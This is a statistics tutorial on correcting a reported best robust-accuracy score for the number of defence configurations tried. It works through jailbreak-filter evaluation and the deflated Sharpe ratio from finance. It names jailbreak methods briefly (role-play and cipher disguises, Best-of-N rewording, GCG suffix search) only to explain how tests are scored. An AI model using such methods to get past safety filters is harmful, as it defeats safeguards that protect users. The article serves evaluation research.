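# Correcting the best robustness result for the number of defences and configurations tried

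## Robust accuracy and what counts as a best-of-N result

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a machine-learning system handles correctly under attack. Researchers use it to compare defences, which are training methods or added checks meant to reduce the harm from hostile inputs. An attacker might slightly alter a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, or reword a forbidden request until a chatbot answers it.

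A team working on a defence usually tests many versions, and the one with the highest score tends to be the one it publishes. On average that score is too high, because each test covers a limited number of inputs and choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. The bias grows with the number of versions tested. Investment researchers face the same problem when they choose the best of many trading strategies by past returns. They can correct for it with the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner's score with the best score expected from the same number of worthless strategies. Reported robust accuracy is also often the highest of many noisy scores, so a similar correction should be possible.

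### A filter and 500 attack prompts

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. The chatbot refuses most of them when they are worded plainly, but users have found jailbreaks, which are disguises that get a harmful request answered. So the company adds a filter, a smaller program that checks each message and blocks the ones it classes as harmful. To test the filter, the company's safety team collects 500 attack prompts, all disguised harmful requests, and counts how many fail to produce a harmful answer. With the current filter, 400 fail, so its robust accuracy, the share of attack prompts that fail, is 80%. The attack success rate, the share that succeed, is 20%. The two figures add up to 100% as long as both count the same items.

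The filter is the defence, and the procedure that produces the disguises is the attack. Neither figure means much without a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker wants a usable answer to a harmful request, knows how the filter works (Carlini and colleagues advise defenders always to assume this), and can type anything into the chat window but cannot alter the program. Someone who broke into the company's servers and switched the filter off would not refute the 80%, because that figure covers only attackers who cannot alter the program.

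A new filter is also compared with a reference system, called the baseline, which in this example is the existing filter with its 80%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested filters around the company's chatbot, Claude, on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The baseline was Claude with no filter, and 86% of the attacks succeeded against it. With the filters, 4.4% succeeded, so robust accuracy on those prompts rose from 14% to 95.6%. A gap that large is convincing without a statistical correction, but the correction matters when a new filter beats an old one by three or four points.

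For such scores to be comparable, the filters must also stay below a fixed refusal rate on harmless messages. A filter that blocks every message has a robust accuracy of 100% but is useless. Anthropic reported that an early prototype resisted attackers well but refused too many harmless questions. The team in the running example therefore considers only filters that stay below the fixed refusal rate.

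### The standard error of a pass/fail score

The 500 prompts stand in for all the attack prompts that users might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of test questions in this way, as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees. The score on the test is then an estimate of the score on the whole population. Call that true value p. Each prompt gives a 1 (no harmful answer) with probability p and a 0 otherwise. One such result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the true one, is the square root of that:

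SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 80% and n = 500, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points. Since p is unknown in practice, the observed score replaces it in the formula. About 95% of the time, the observed score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, here 3.5 points. An observed 80% is therefore consistent with a true score between about 76.5% and 83.5%.

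Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. For a true robust accuracy of 80%:

| Test prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.32 | ± 12.4 |
| 100 | 4.00 | ± 7.8 |
| 150 | 3.27 | ± 6.4 |
| 500 | 1.79 | ± 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | ± 0.8 |

Most jailbreak research falls in the upper rows of the table. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) puts the usual size of a jailbreak test set at 100 to 500 prompts and cites papers that used 40 or 50.

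Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail today and work tomorrow. People sometimes count this noise separately, but with one answer per prompt, the formula already includes it in p(1 − p). The formula doesn't account for connections between prompts. If 50 of the 500 use the same role-play template, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the test provides less information than its size suggests. Miller found that on a reading-comprehension test whose questions come in groups, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. For a jailbreak set built from templates, a standard error of 1.79 points is probably too small.

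A filter whose true robust accuracy is exactly 80% will score 83% or better on about one in twenty sets of 500 prompts. For a single filter chosen in advance, a score of 83% would be fair, if not overwhelming, evidence of an improvement on the old one. A team that tests many filters has many chances to get such a score by luck.

### How one row out of 120 reaches the paper

Suppose the team has four ideas for a better filter. It tries each idea with five sets of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Because training starts from random numbers, the team repeats every run with three random seeds. It also tries two system prompts, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 configurations, each a full setting of the defence, including the seed. Scoring several checkpoints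 from each run (copies of the filter saved at different moments of training) would raise the number further. The team tests all 120 configurations on the same 500 prompts, and the paper reports only the best one.

A company that wants a strong filter should try more than one, and readers mostly want to hear about the one that worked, so reporting the best result isn't cheating. Miller describes a general "highest number is best" mentality in evaluations of language models, in which papers put the top score in bold, often without testing whether the lead is more than noise.

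A trial is one configuration whose score someone saw and could have chosen to report, and N is the number of trials. A best-of-N result is the highest of the N scores, reported as the winner's score. Selection inflation is the expected amount by which that reported score exceeds the winner's true score. The winning filter may well be the best of the 120, but its true score is probably lower than the reported one.

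Developers are often open about this searching. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, on the successor to the filters above, mentions many approaches tried before the final combination. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their filters are probes, small classifiers that use the chatbot's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared several existing designs with new ones of their own, trained probes from many random seeds, and took two more designs from the output of an automated search program. For the rival approach, in which a language model does the filtering, they tried eight alternative prompts, saw no significant gain and kept the original.

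They also kept their training, validation and test prompts separate, which matters more here than how many things they tried. If a team chooses its winner on validation prompts and then scores it on other prompts, the luck that helped it win does not carry over into the final score, provided the test scores never influence the choice. Such a score is not a best-of-N result in the sense used here. Kramár and colleagues also report that choosing among seeds led to probes that did better on the test data as well as the validation data, so a search can find real differences even between configurations that differ only in their random seed.

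Work on image classifiers was less careful for a while. Adversarial training, the standard defence, means training the classifier on images that an attack has altered. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained over 75 models for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found that the leading result of the time, from a method called TRADES, relied on picking the checkpoint that did best on the test set. In their rerun, that checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 55.9%, compared with 49.4% for the model at the end of training. Most of that 6.5-point gap is probably real, since they saw robustness decay late in training on all four image datasets they tried. But when a team chooses and grades a checkpoint on the same images, nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the gain is luck. The practice has since changed, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*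 (2023) describes choosing the checkpoint on held-out validation data as the default.

### The attacker's best of N

In the jailbreak literature, "best of N" usually refers to the number of attempts an attacker makes, rather than the number of defences and configurations tried. The Best-of-N jailbreak sends the same harmful request repeatedly, with a random change to the wording or typography each time, and counts as successful if any attempt gets through.

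Repeated tries can greatly raise an attack's measured success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack reached 89% and an older one 31% against the same chatbot. The first attack drew 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if at least one of them worked, while the older attack drew only one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore very weak evidence about which attack is better.

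The attacker's maximum and the developer's maximum are calculated in similar ways but mean different things. An attacker who gets a usable answer on the 300th attempt has lost only time on the 299 failures. Repetition is therefore a real capability, and a threat model should state how many attempts it allows. A filter that did well on these 500 prompts by chance gives the developer no lasting benefit, because it will meet other prompts once it is in use.

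(The attacker's gains are not always real either. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% when a language model graded the answers.)

From here on, N is the number of configurations the developer tried, and K is the number of attempts the attacker made. A "trial" is always a configuration of the defence, although Beyer and colleagues use the word for an attacker's attempt when they write of "single-trial" and "many-trial" jailbreaks.

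### A maximum over defences of a minimum over attacks

A serious test uses more than one attack. Suppose the team disguises each of the 500 requests in two ways, once as role play and once in a cipher. The role play works on 60 requests against a given filter and the cipher works on 70, with 30 requests on both lists. Robust accuracy is therefore 88% against the role play alone and 86% against the cipher alone. But an attacker can pick whichever disguise works on each request. At least one works on 60 + 70 − 30 = 100 requests, so robust accuracy against the pair is 80%.

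Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting, in which the worst attack is found separately for each item, although they add that in practice the result is often close to that of the single worst attack. In symbols, let s(d, a, x) be 1 if configuration d handles item x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. Then

R(d) = mean over items x of [ min over attacks a of s(d, a, x) ]

reported score = max over configurations d of R(d)

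Adding an attack can only lower R(d) or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a configuration can never lower the reported score.

The minimum over attacks and the maximum over configurations do not cancel out, because running too few attacks and trying too many configurations both overstate the score. The minimum is part of what the team wants to measure, which is how the filter holds up against the worst attack the threat model permits. The team can run only some of the permitted attacks, so, leaving sampling noise aside, R(d) is an upper bound on the real robustness, and a weak set of attacks leaves it far too high. The maximum is not part of what the team wants to measure, because the company will deploy only one of the 120 filters. A correction for the number of configurations does not account for attacks the team didn't run.

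Taking the minimum over attempts also introduces a selection error, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues point out that every additional attempt gives the judge, human or automated, another chance to flag a harmless answer as harmful. If the judge does so 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, a request that never produced a harmful answer still has a 39.5% chance of counting as broken after 50 attempts.

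Limited compute links the two searches. GCG, a widely used attack that looks for a string of characters to append to the request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt at its default settings, according to Beyer and colleagues. For 500 prompts and 120 configurations, that is about 15 billion passes. A team in this position has good reason to choose its winner with a fixed set of prompts, which takes far less compute, and to run GCG only on the winner, if at all.

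## One hundred equal defences: how the best score grows with the number of trials

To see how much luck alone can add, suppose the team builds 100 filters, each with a true robust accuracy of exactly 80%, the same as the filter already in use. The team scores each filter on its own fresh set of 500 attack prompts and reports the highest score. The winner is no better than the other 99 and would average 80% on new prompts.

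Even so, the highest score will be about 84.5% on average, so the selection inflation is about 4.5 percentage points. This artificial case isolates the effect of the number of trials on the best score. Real teams usually reuse one set of prompts for every configuration, which makes the inflation smaller, and their configurations usually differ in quality.

### The average best of 100

Each score is 80% plus an error. With 500 prompts the standard error, written σ from here on, is 1.79 points, and the errors closely follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Dividing each error by σ turns it into a standard normal draw, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So the question is how large the largest of N standard normal draws is on average. Call that number m(N). Then

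expected best score = p + m(N) × σ

For 100 draws, m(N) is 2.51. Multiplying it by σ, 1.79 points, gives 4.49 points, which is how the expected best score reaches 84.5%. The same values of m(N) apply to every accuracy and test size, because only p and σ change.

There is no simple formula for m(N), but a computer can find it easily. The largest of N independent draws is below x only if all N are below x, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

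m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all x.

The inflation also varies little from one search to the next. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on the largest value in a normal sample, gives a formula for the maximum's standard deviation, which for 100 draws is 0.43 times that of a single draw. The winner's score therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.77 points, and in about nine searches out of ten it will fall between 83.4% and 85.6%. A single filter has a 5% chance of scoring 83% or better, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 99.4%.

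### The upper bound σ√(2 ln N)

The integral gives numbers but doesn't show how they depend on N. A short proof, which appears in textbooks such as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), gives an upper bound that does. It uses the moment generating function of an error Z, which is the average of e^(sZ) for a chosen positive number s. For a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ,

E[e^(sZ)] = e^(σ²s²/2)

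where E stands for the average. Now let Z₁, …, Z_N be the errors of the N scores and let M be the largest of them. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality):

e^(s·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(sM)]

Next, e^(sM) is one of the N numbers e^(sZ₁), …, e^(sZ_N). All of them are positive, so it cannot exceed their sum. The average of that sum is N times the moment generating function:

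E[e^(sM)] ≤ N e^(σ²s²/2)

Putting the two lines together, taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/s + σ²s/2

This is true for every positive s, so we may pick the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. The first term falls as s grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at s = √(2 ln N)/σ. Substituting that value leaves

E[M] ≤ σ √(2 ln N)

For N = 100, ln N is 4.605 and √(2 ln N) is 3.03. Multiplying this by 1.79 points gives 5.43 points, so the expected best score cannot exceed 85.4%.

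The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, because it adds up N averages, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent. If half of the 100 filters were near-copies of one another, or if their prompts overlapped, the expected best score would still be at most 85.4%.

Dependence between the errors changes how close the expected maximum comes to the bound. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all N, and it is loosest when the errors are all the same. For two filters, the bound is 1.18σ. The expected maximum is 0.56σ if their errors are independent, and 0 if their errors are always identical, because both filters then get the same score.

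If the errors are independent, the maximum grows at the same rate as the bound. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) quotes a lower bound for independent normal errors, σ√(ln N)/√(π ln 2), which also grows with √(ln N). Full independence isn't necessary. *Bounding the Maximum* (Hartigan, 2013) recalls a classical result that the maximum of a long sequence of normal variables behaves in the limit as if they were independent, provided the correlation between distant members dies away fast enough.

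Some kinds of dependence raise the expected maximum above its independent value. If two filters' errors are always equal and opposite, the expected maximum is 0.80σ instead of 0.56σ. For normal errors, an inequality limits this increase. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) takes it from earlier work by Lai and Robbins. The largest error cannot exceed a threshold a by more than the sum of all the individual excesses over a. If a is set so that each error has a 1/N chance of exceeding it, taking expectations shows that the expected maximum is at most 2.67σ for N = 100. This is only 6% more than the 2.51σ for independent errors, so for the 100 equal filters the worst possible dependence would raise the expected best score from 84.5% to about 84.8%.

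The bound also holds for real pass/fail scores, provided that the true accuracy is at least 50%. The proof used the normal distribution only for its moment generating function, so the bound holds for any errors whose moment generating function is no larger. For a pass/fail result, that function depends on the variance calculated after weighting each pass by e^s. The weighting shifts the pass rate from p towards 1, which reduces the variance p(1 − p) if p is above 50% but can increase it, up to a maximum of ¼, if p is below 50%. For a defence with a true robust accuracy of 10%, the bound therefore requires the more cautious σ = 1/(2√n), which is 2.24 percentage points for 500 prompts.

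### Exact values against two approximations

√(2 ln N) is an upper bound on m(N), but people often use it as an estimate, and it is a poor estimate for realistic numbers of trials. The table compares the exact values of m(N) with this formula and with a better approximation based on two quantiles. The last column uses the exact m(N) to give the expected best score among N equal filters, each with a true score of 80% and tested on 500 prompts.

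| Trials N | Exact m(N) | √(2 ln N) | Error of √(2 ln N) | Two-quantile formula | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | +109% | 0.52 | 81.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | +39% | 1.57 | 82.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | +31% | 1.90 | 83.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | +21% | 2.53 | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | +15% | 3.26 | 85.8% |

At 100 trials the square-root formula is about 20% too high. A team that corrected with it would subtract 5.4 points when luck had added only 4.5, and might dismiss a real improvement of one point. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it as an estimate unless the number of draws is "fantastically large". In their table it is still 6% too high at a billion draws.

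They also work out where the gap comes from. To a first approximation,

m(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N))

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At N = 100 the second term is 0.48, which accounts for nearly all of the gap of 0.53. It does shrink as N grows, but only about as fast as √(ln N) rises.

The two-quantile formula is

m(N) ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

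Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the quantile, the point below which a standard normal draw falls with probability q. For N = 100, the first quantile is 2.33, which one draw in 100 exceeds, and the second is 2.68, which one draw in 272 exceeds. The formula gives them weights of 0.42 and 0.58. Euler's constant γ appears because the maximum of many normal draws, once shifted and rescaled, approximately follows the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is γ. The shift is the first quantile and the scale is the distance between the two quantiles, so the expected maximum is approximately the first quantile plus γ times that distance, which can be rearranged into the formula above.

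The approximation's largest error in the table is at N = 2, where it is 0.04 too low to two decimals. That amounts to less than a tenth of a point of robust accuracy in this example. Investment researchers use the same formula in the deflated Sharpe ratio. For robust accuracy there is little reason to approximate, since m(N) depends only on N and anyone can look it up. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web essay that compares a dozen methods, recommends computing the values once by numerical integration and keeping them in a table.

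### More trials or more prompts

The first ten trials add 2.8 points to the expected best score, the next 90 add 1.7, and the next 900 add only 1.3. The gains shrink because the tail of the normal distribution thins out so fast. About one draw in 44 lands more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 more than three, and one in 31,600 more than four. The chance of landing more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the team needs about e^(x²/2) trials to expect about one such draw. Solving N = e^(x²/2) for x gives √(2 ln N) again.

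The 2.5σ figure for N = 100 depends on the errors having a thin tail. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) lists bounds for when only the errors' variance is known. For N independent errors with a common distribution, the expected maximum can be as high as σ(N − 1)/√(2N − 1), a result from 1954. This bound is 7.0σ at N = 100 and grows with the square root of N. To reach it, the errors would have to be tiny nearly always and enormous occasionally, which isn't how the error in a score averaged over 500 independent prompts behaves.

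Because the best score grows slowly with the number of trials, a rough count is often good enough. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, needed the number of candidate models that an automated search had tried, but knew only that it was around 20 to 60. Over that range, √(2 ln N) rises from 2.45 to 2.86. The exact m(N) rises slightly more, from 1.87 to 2.32, a difference of 0.8 points in the 500-prompt example. But treating 100 trials as one would miss the whole 4.5 points.

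It also limits how much luck can explain. DasGupta and colleagues put m(N) at 5.71 for 100 million draws, so with a baseline of 80% on 500 independent prompts, even that many equal filters would have an expected best score of only about 90%. If a team with a few hundred trials reports 95% under the same conditions, selection is not the reason, though a weak attack might be.

Test size has a much stronger effect. Inflation is m(N) times √(p(1 − p)/n), so for a true robust accuracy of 80% the normal approximation gives these amounts, in percentage points:

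| Prompts per filter | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 150 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Luck raises the best score among ten equal filters tested on 100 prompts more than it raises the best score among 1,000 tested on 500 prompts. Small jailbreak test sets are therefore a bigger worry than long searches, and combining the two is worst.

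The inflation is proportional to the standard error, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The team could instead halve it by trying fewer filters, but m(N) falls so slowly that they would have to cut the search from 100 filters to about six. More prompts will be the better choice for most teams, since a search of six filters might miss a good one.

### Scores close to 100%

The normal approximation breaks down when the scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose the 100 filters are much better, each with a true robust accuracy of 98%, and the team has only 100 prompts for each. The standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02/100), or 1.4 points, so the approximation gives an expected best score of 98 + 2.51 × 1.4 = 101.5%, which is impossible. The upper bound of 102.2% is still true, but it is useless because no score can exceed 100% anyway.

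The bell curve is symmetric, and these scores are not. A filter that lets through two attacks in 100 on average can do at most two better than that, but it can easily do four or five worse. The remedy is to count passes directly. Let F(k) be the probability that one filter handles at most k of its n prompts correctly, which comes from the binomial distribution:

F(k) = sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

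where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. With independent scores, all N filters handle at most k prompts with probability F(k)^N. The expected best count is then

E[best count] = n − sum over k from 0 to n − 1 of F(k)^N

and dividing by n gives the score. A spreadsheet can do this in one column.

In the 98% example most of the answer comes from a single term. One filter handles all 100 prompts correctly with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%. The chance that none of the 100 filters manages it is 0.867¹⁰⁰, about one in 1.5 million. So the winner practically always scores 100%, usually in a tie with about a dozen others, and the inflation is 2.0 points, the whole distance to the ceiling. With fewer trials the two calculations compare as follows:

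| Trials N | Normal approximation | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 100.2% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 100.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 101.5% | 100.0% |

For the original example, with 80% accuracy and 500 prompts, the exact binomial answer is 84.4% and the normal approximation gives 84.5%. The difference that matters is the expected number of successful attacks per test, which is 100 there and only two here. The approximation also works at high accuracy if the test is large enough. At 98% with 10,000 prompts, a filter lets through 200 attacks on average, and both methods give about 98.3% for the best of 100.

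Viakhirev and colleagues found the same failure with real test results. They repeatedly drew small tests from stored answers of image and data classifiers, giving each of eight candidates its own eight items. In three pools where every candidate had a true accuracy above 95%, a normal model predicted that the best score would exceed the best true accuracy by 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points. Across all their experiments, the normal model's error shrank as the tests grew, with the measured inflation typically rising from 60% of the prediction at 16 total items to 96% at 1,024. In a small minority of cases, mostly with large tests and extreme pass rates, the normal model predicted too little inflation.

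Scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits the inflation but also makes a perfect score less informative. If the 100 filters had a true robust accuracy of 95% instead of 98%, each would have only a 0.6% chance of handling all 100 prompts correctly, but there would still be a 45% chance that at least one did. The team could then report 100% for a filter that lets through one attack in twenty.

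## The deflated Sharpe ratio in investment research

Investment analysts choose trading strategies much as the team chooses filters, but they have only one test set, the record of past prices. They run backtests, which simulate what a strategy would have earned on those prices. One popular kind of strategy holds a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days. With m up to 50 and n up to 200, this strategy has more than 8,700 versions, and a computer can test them all on the same prices. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) write that analysts can now backtest millions of strategies, and that researchers and investors tend to report only the positive outcomes.

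The reported strategies often perform worse than their original results suggest. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) cites work by McLean and Pontiff, who followed 97 published predictors of stock returns and found that returns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. Traders who copy a published strategy may account for part of the larger drop, but luck in the original search is a likely explanation for the rest.

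Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, compare an unreported search to an old fraud. A manager e-mails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest in the same way. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts and may want to give him their savings. They would think differently if they knew about the other 10,230 people. Bailey and colleagues also grant that most analysts who hide their failed backtests probably believe in the one they show.

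### Sharpe ratios and the minimum backtest length

Analysts usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return in excess of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that earns an average of 0.05% a day above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. Analysts normally quote the ratio per year. Over 252 trading days, the average return grows 252-fold but the standard deviation grows only √252-fold (about 15.9), so the annualised Sharpe ratio is about 0.79.

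If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the annualised estimate from y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y. The highest estimate among N independent worthless strategies therefore has an expected value of m(N)/√y, with the same m(N) as for the filters. With one year of data, the expected best of ten is about 1.57 by the two-quantile formula. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, gives about 3.3 for 1,000 backtests. That figure also assumes a standard error of 1, and with ten years of data it would be about 1.0.

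Bailey and colleagues turn the formula around to find how much history a search needs. To keep the expected best Sharpe ratio among N worthless strategies down to a chosen level S, the backtest must cover at least

minimum backtest length = (m(N)/S)² years

For S = 1, two years of data are enough for up to seven independent trials, and five years are enough for up to 45. For 1,000 trials, about ten and a half years are needed. The paper also gives 2 ln(N)/S² as an easily remembered upper bound. This is the square-root approximation again, and for 45 trials it gives 7.6 years instead of five.

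With 45 independent trials on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio among worthless strategies has an expected value of 1, but the chance that it reaches 1 is only 44%. The paper therefore overstates the risk when it claims that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations on that much data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. The paper also acknowledges that keeping to the minimum length does not guarantee safety.

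### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio builds on a statistic that Bailey and López de Prado had published in 2012 for a single strategy with no search behind it. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio compares an observed Sharpe ratio, SR, with a threshold, SR*:

PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

T is the number of returns in the sample. If the returns are daily, SR and SR* must be daily too. The square root in the denominator, divided by √(T − 1), is the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, so the fraction is the number of standard errors between the observed value and the threshold. Φ converts that number into a probability.

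Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a great deal, which gives it negative skewness. If the sample contains no crash, the average return looks too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors raise the Sharpe ratio. Negative skewness therefore increases the standard error. Kurtosis measures how fat the tails are, and is 3 for the normal distribution. Fat tails make the standard deviation harder to estimate, which also increases the standard error. With normal returns, the expression under the root reduces to 1 + SR²/2, which is nearly 1 for daily data.

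Suppose a strategy has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 1,260 daily returns. The daily ratio is 0.0945. Suppose also that the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which are fairly extreme values. The skewness term adds 0.283 under the square root and the kurtosis term adds 0.020, so the square root is 1.142. Against a threshold of zero, the fraction is 0.0945 × 35.48 / 1.142 = 2.94, and the probabilistic Sharpe ratio is 99.8%.

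The 99.8% is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly zero would have scored lower than this one did. People usually read it as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero, but the two probabilities differ if most strategies are worthless.

### A hurdle in place of zero

If the analyst tried 100 strategies before finding this one, zero is the wrong threshold. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the same formula with SR* set to the hurdle,

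SR₀ = √V × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials, and the bracket is the two-quantile approximation to m(N). The result's authors later named it the False Strategy theorem. The hurdle keeps rising with N, so no Sharpe ratio is high enough to prove skill unless the number of trials is known.

The quantiles come from matching the maximum to a Gumbel distribution. The chance that all N draws stay below a high value x is Φ(x)^N, which is close to e^(−N(1 − Φ(x))). This chance is about e^(−1), or 37%, at the 1 − 1/N quantile and about e^(−1/e), or 69%, at the 1 − 1/(Ne) quantile. The standard Gumbel distribution reaches these same probabilities at 0 and 1, so the two quantiles correspond to those points.

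Suppose the annualised Sharpe ratios of the analyst's trials have a standard deviation of 0.447, which is what pure noise would give over five years. The hurdle for 100 trials is then 2.53 × 0.447 = 1.13. The observed Sharpe ratio of 1.5 exceeds it by only 0.37.

| Trials N | Hurdle (annualised) | Deflated value, normal returns | Deflated value, skewness −3, kurtosis 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
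| 10 | 0.70 | 96% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 79% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% | 53% |

Analysts often require a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95%. The strategy passes if it was the only one tried and clearly fails if it was the best of 100. Accounting for skewness and kurtosis changes whether it passes only if it was the best of ten.

### 8,800 rules for trading a random walk

Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, so no trading rule could have any skill. They then searched for the best monthly rule among 8,800 combinations of entry day, number of days to hold, loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The winner entered on the 11th business day of the month and held for four days. Its annualised Sharpe ratio was 1.27, which is 2.83 standard errors above zero and gives a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of 99.8%.

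The published figures are enough to deflate this result. The fraction inside Φ is proportional to the gap between the observed Sharpe ratio and the threshold, so raising the threshold reduces the 2.83 in proportion to that gap. For pure noise over four years, √V is 0.5. If the 8,800 rules were independent, the threshold would be 3.83 × 0.5 = 1.91, and the deflated value would be about 8%.

The trials are far from independent. A rule that holds for four days and one that holds for five, starting on the same day, make nearly the same trades. But the verdict doesn't depend on the exact count, because the deflated value is below 95% for any count of five or more independent trials. It is 76% with 20 trials and about 50% with 100.

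Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describe an online program that demonstrates this kind of search. It finds the best rule on one half of a random price series and then applies it to the other half. In one run, the best rule's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18. In another run, included as an illustration, the deflated Sharpe ratio on the first half was 37%, and the Sharpe ratio on the second half was −0.23.

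### 901 ways to trade PepsiCo against Coca-Cola

In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, Graziano (2026) applied the correction to pairs trading using real prices for PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. Pairs trading bets that two related stocks will return to their usual relation after drifting apart. Graziano tried 901 combinations of two thresholds, one for opening a trade and one for closing it, on data from 2018 to 2023. The best combination had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.67 from nine trades.

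Much of the profit came from February to April 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. Without those months, the same thresholds still performed best, but their Sharpe ratio was only 0.28. Graziano deflated this lower figure and got 0.423. A value below 0.5 means that the best Sharpe ratio was below the hurdle.

With about 1,200 daily returns, a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 gives a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of roughly 73% against a threshold of zero, before deflation lowers it further. The strategy would therefore have failed a 95% test even if Graziano had tried nothing else.

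Graziano doesn't report V, but the other figures imply a hurdle of about 0.37 and a √V of about 0.11. Independent worthless strategies would have had a √V of about 0.46 over the same period. The 901 policies traded the same two stocks at slightly different thresholds, so their results were bound to be similar. Using 0.46 with N = 901 would have given a deflated value below 1%. A user can account for similar trials by using the small measured V, or by grouping them into clusters and counting the clusters, but treating them as independent noise makes the correction much too harsh.

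From 2023 onwards the strategy made one trade and lost about $28,000. The loss is consistent with the warning, but Graziano also found that the relation between the two stocks had changed sign, which could have made even a strategy with real skill in 2018 fail.

### Objections to the deflated value

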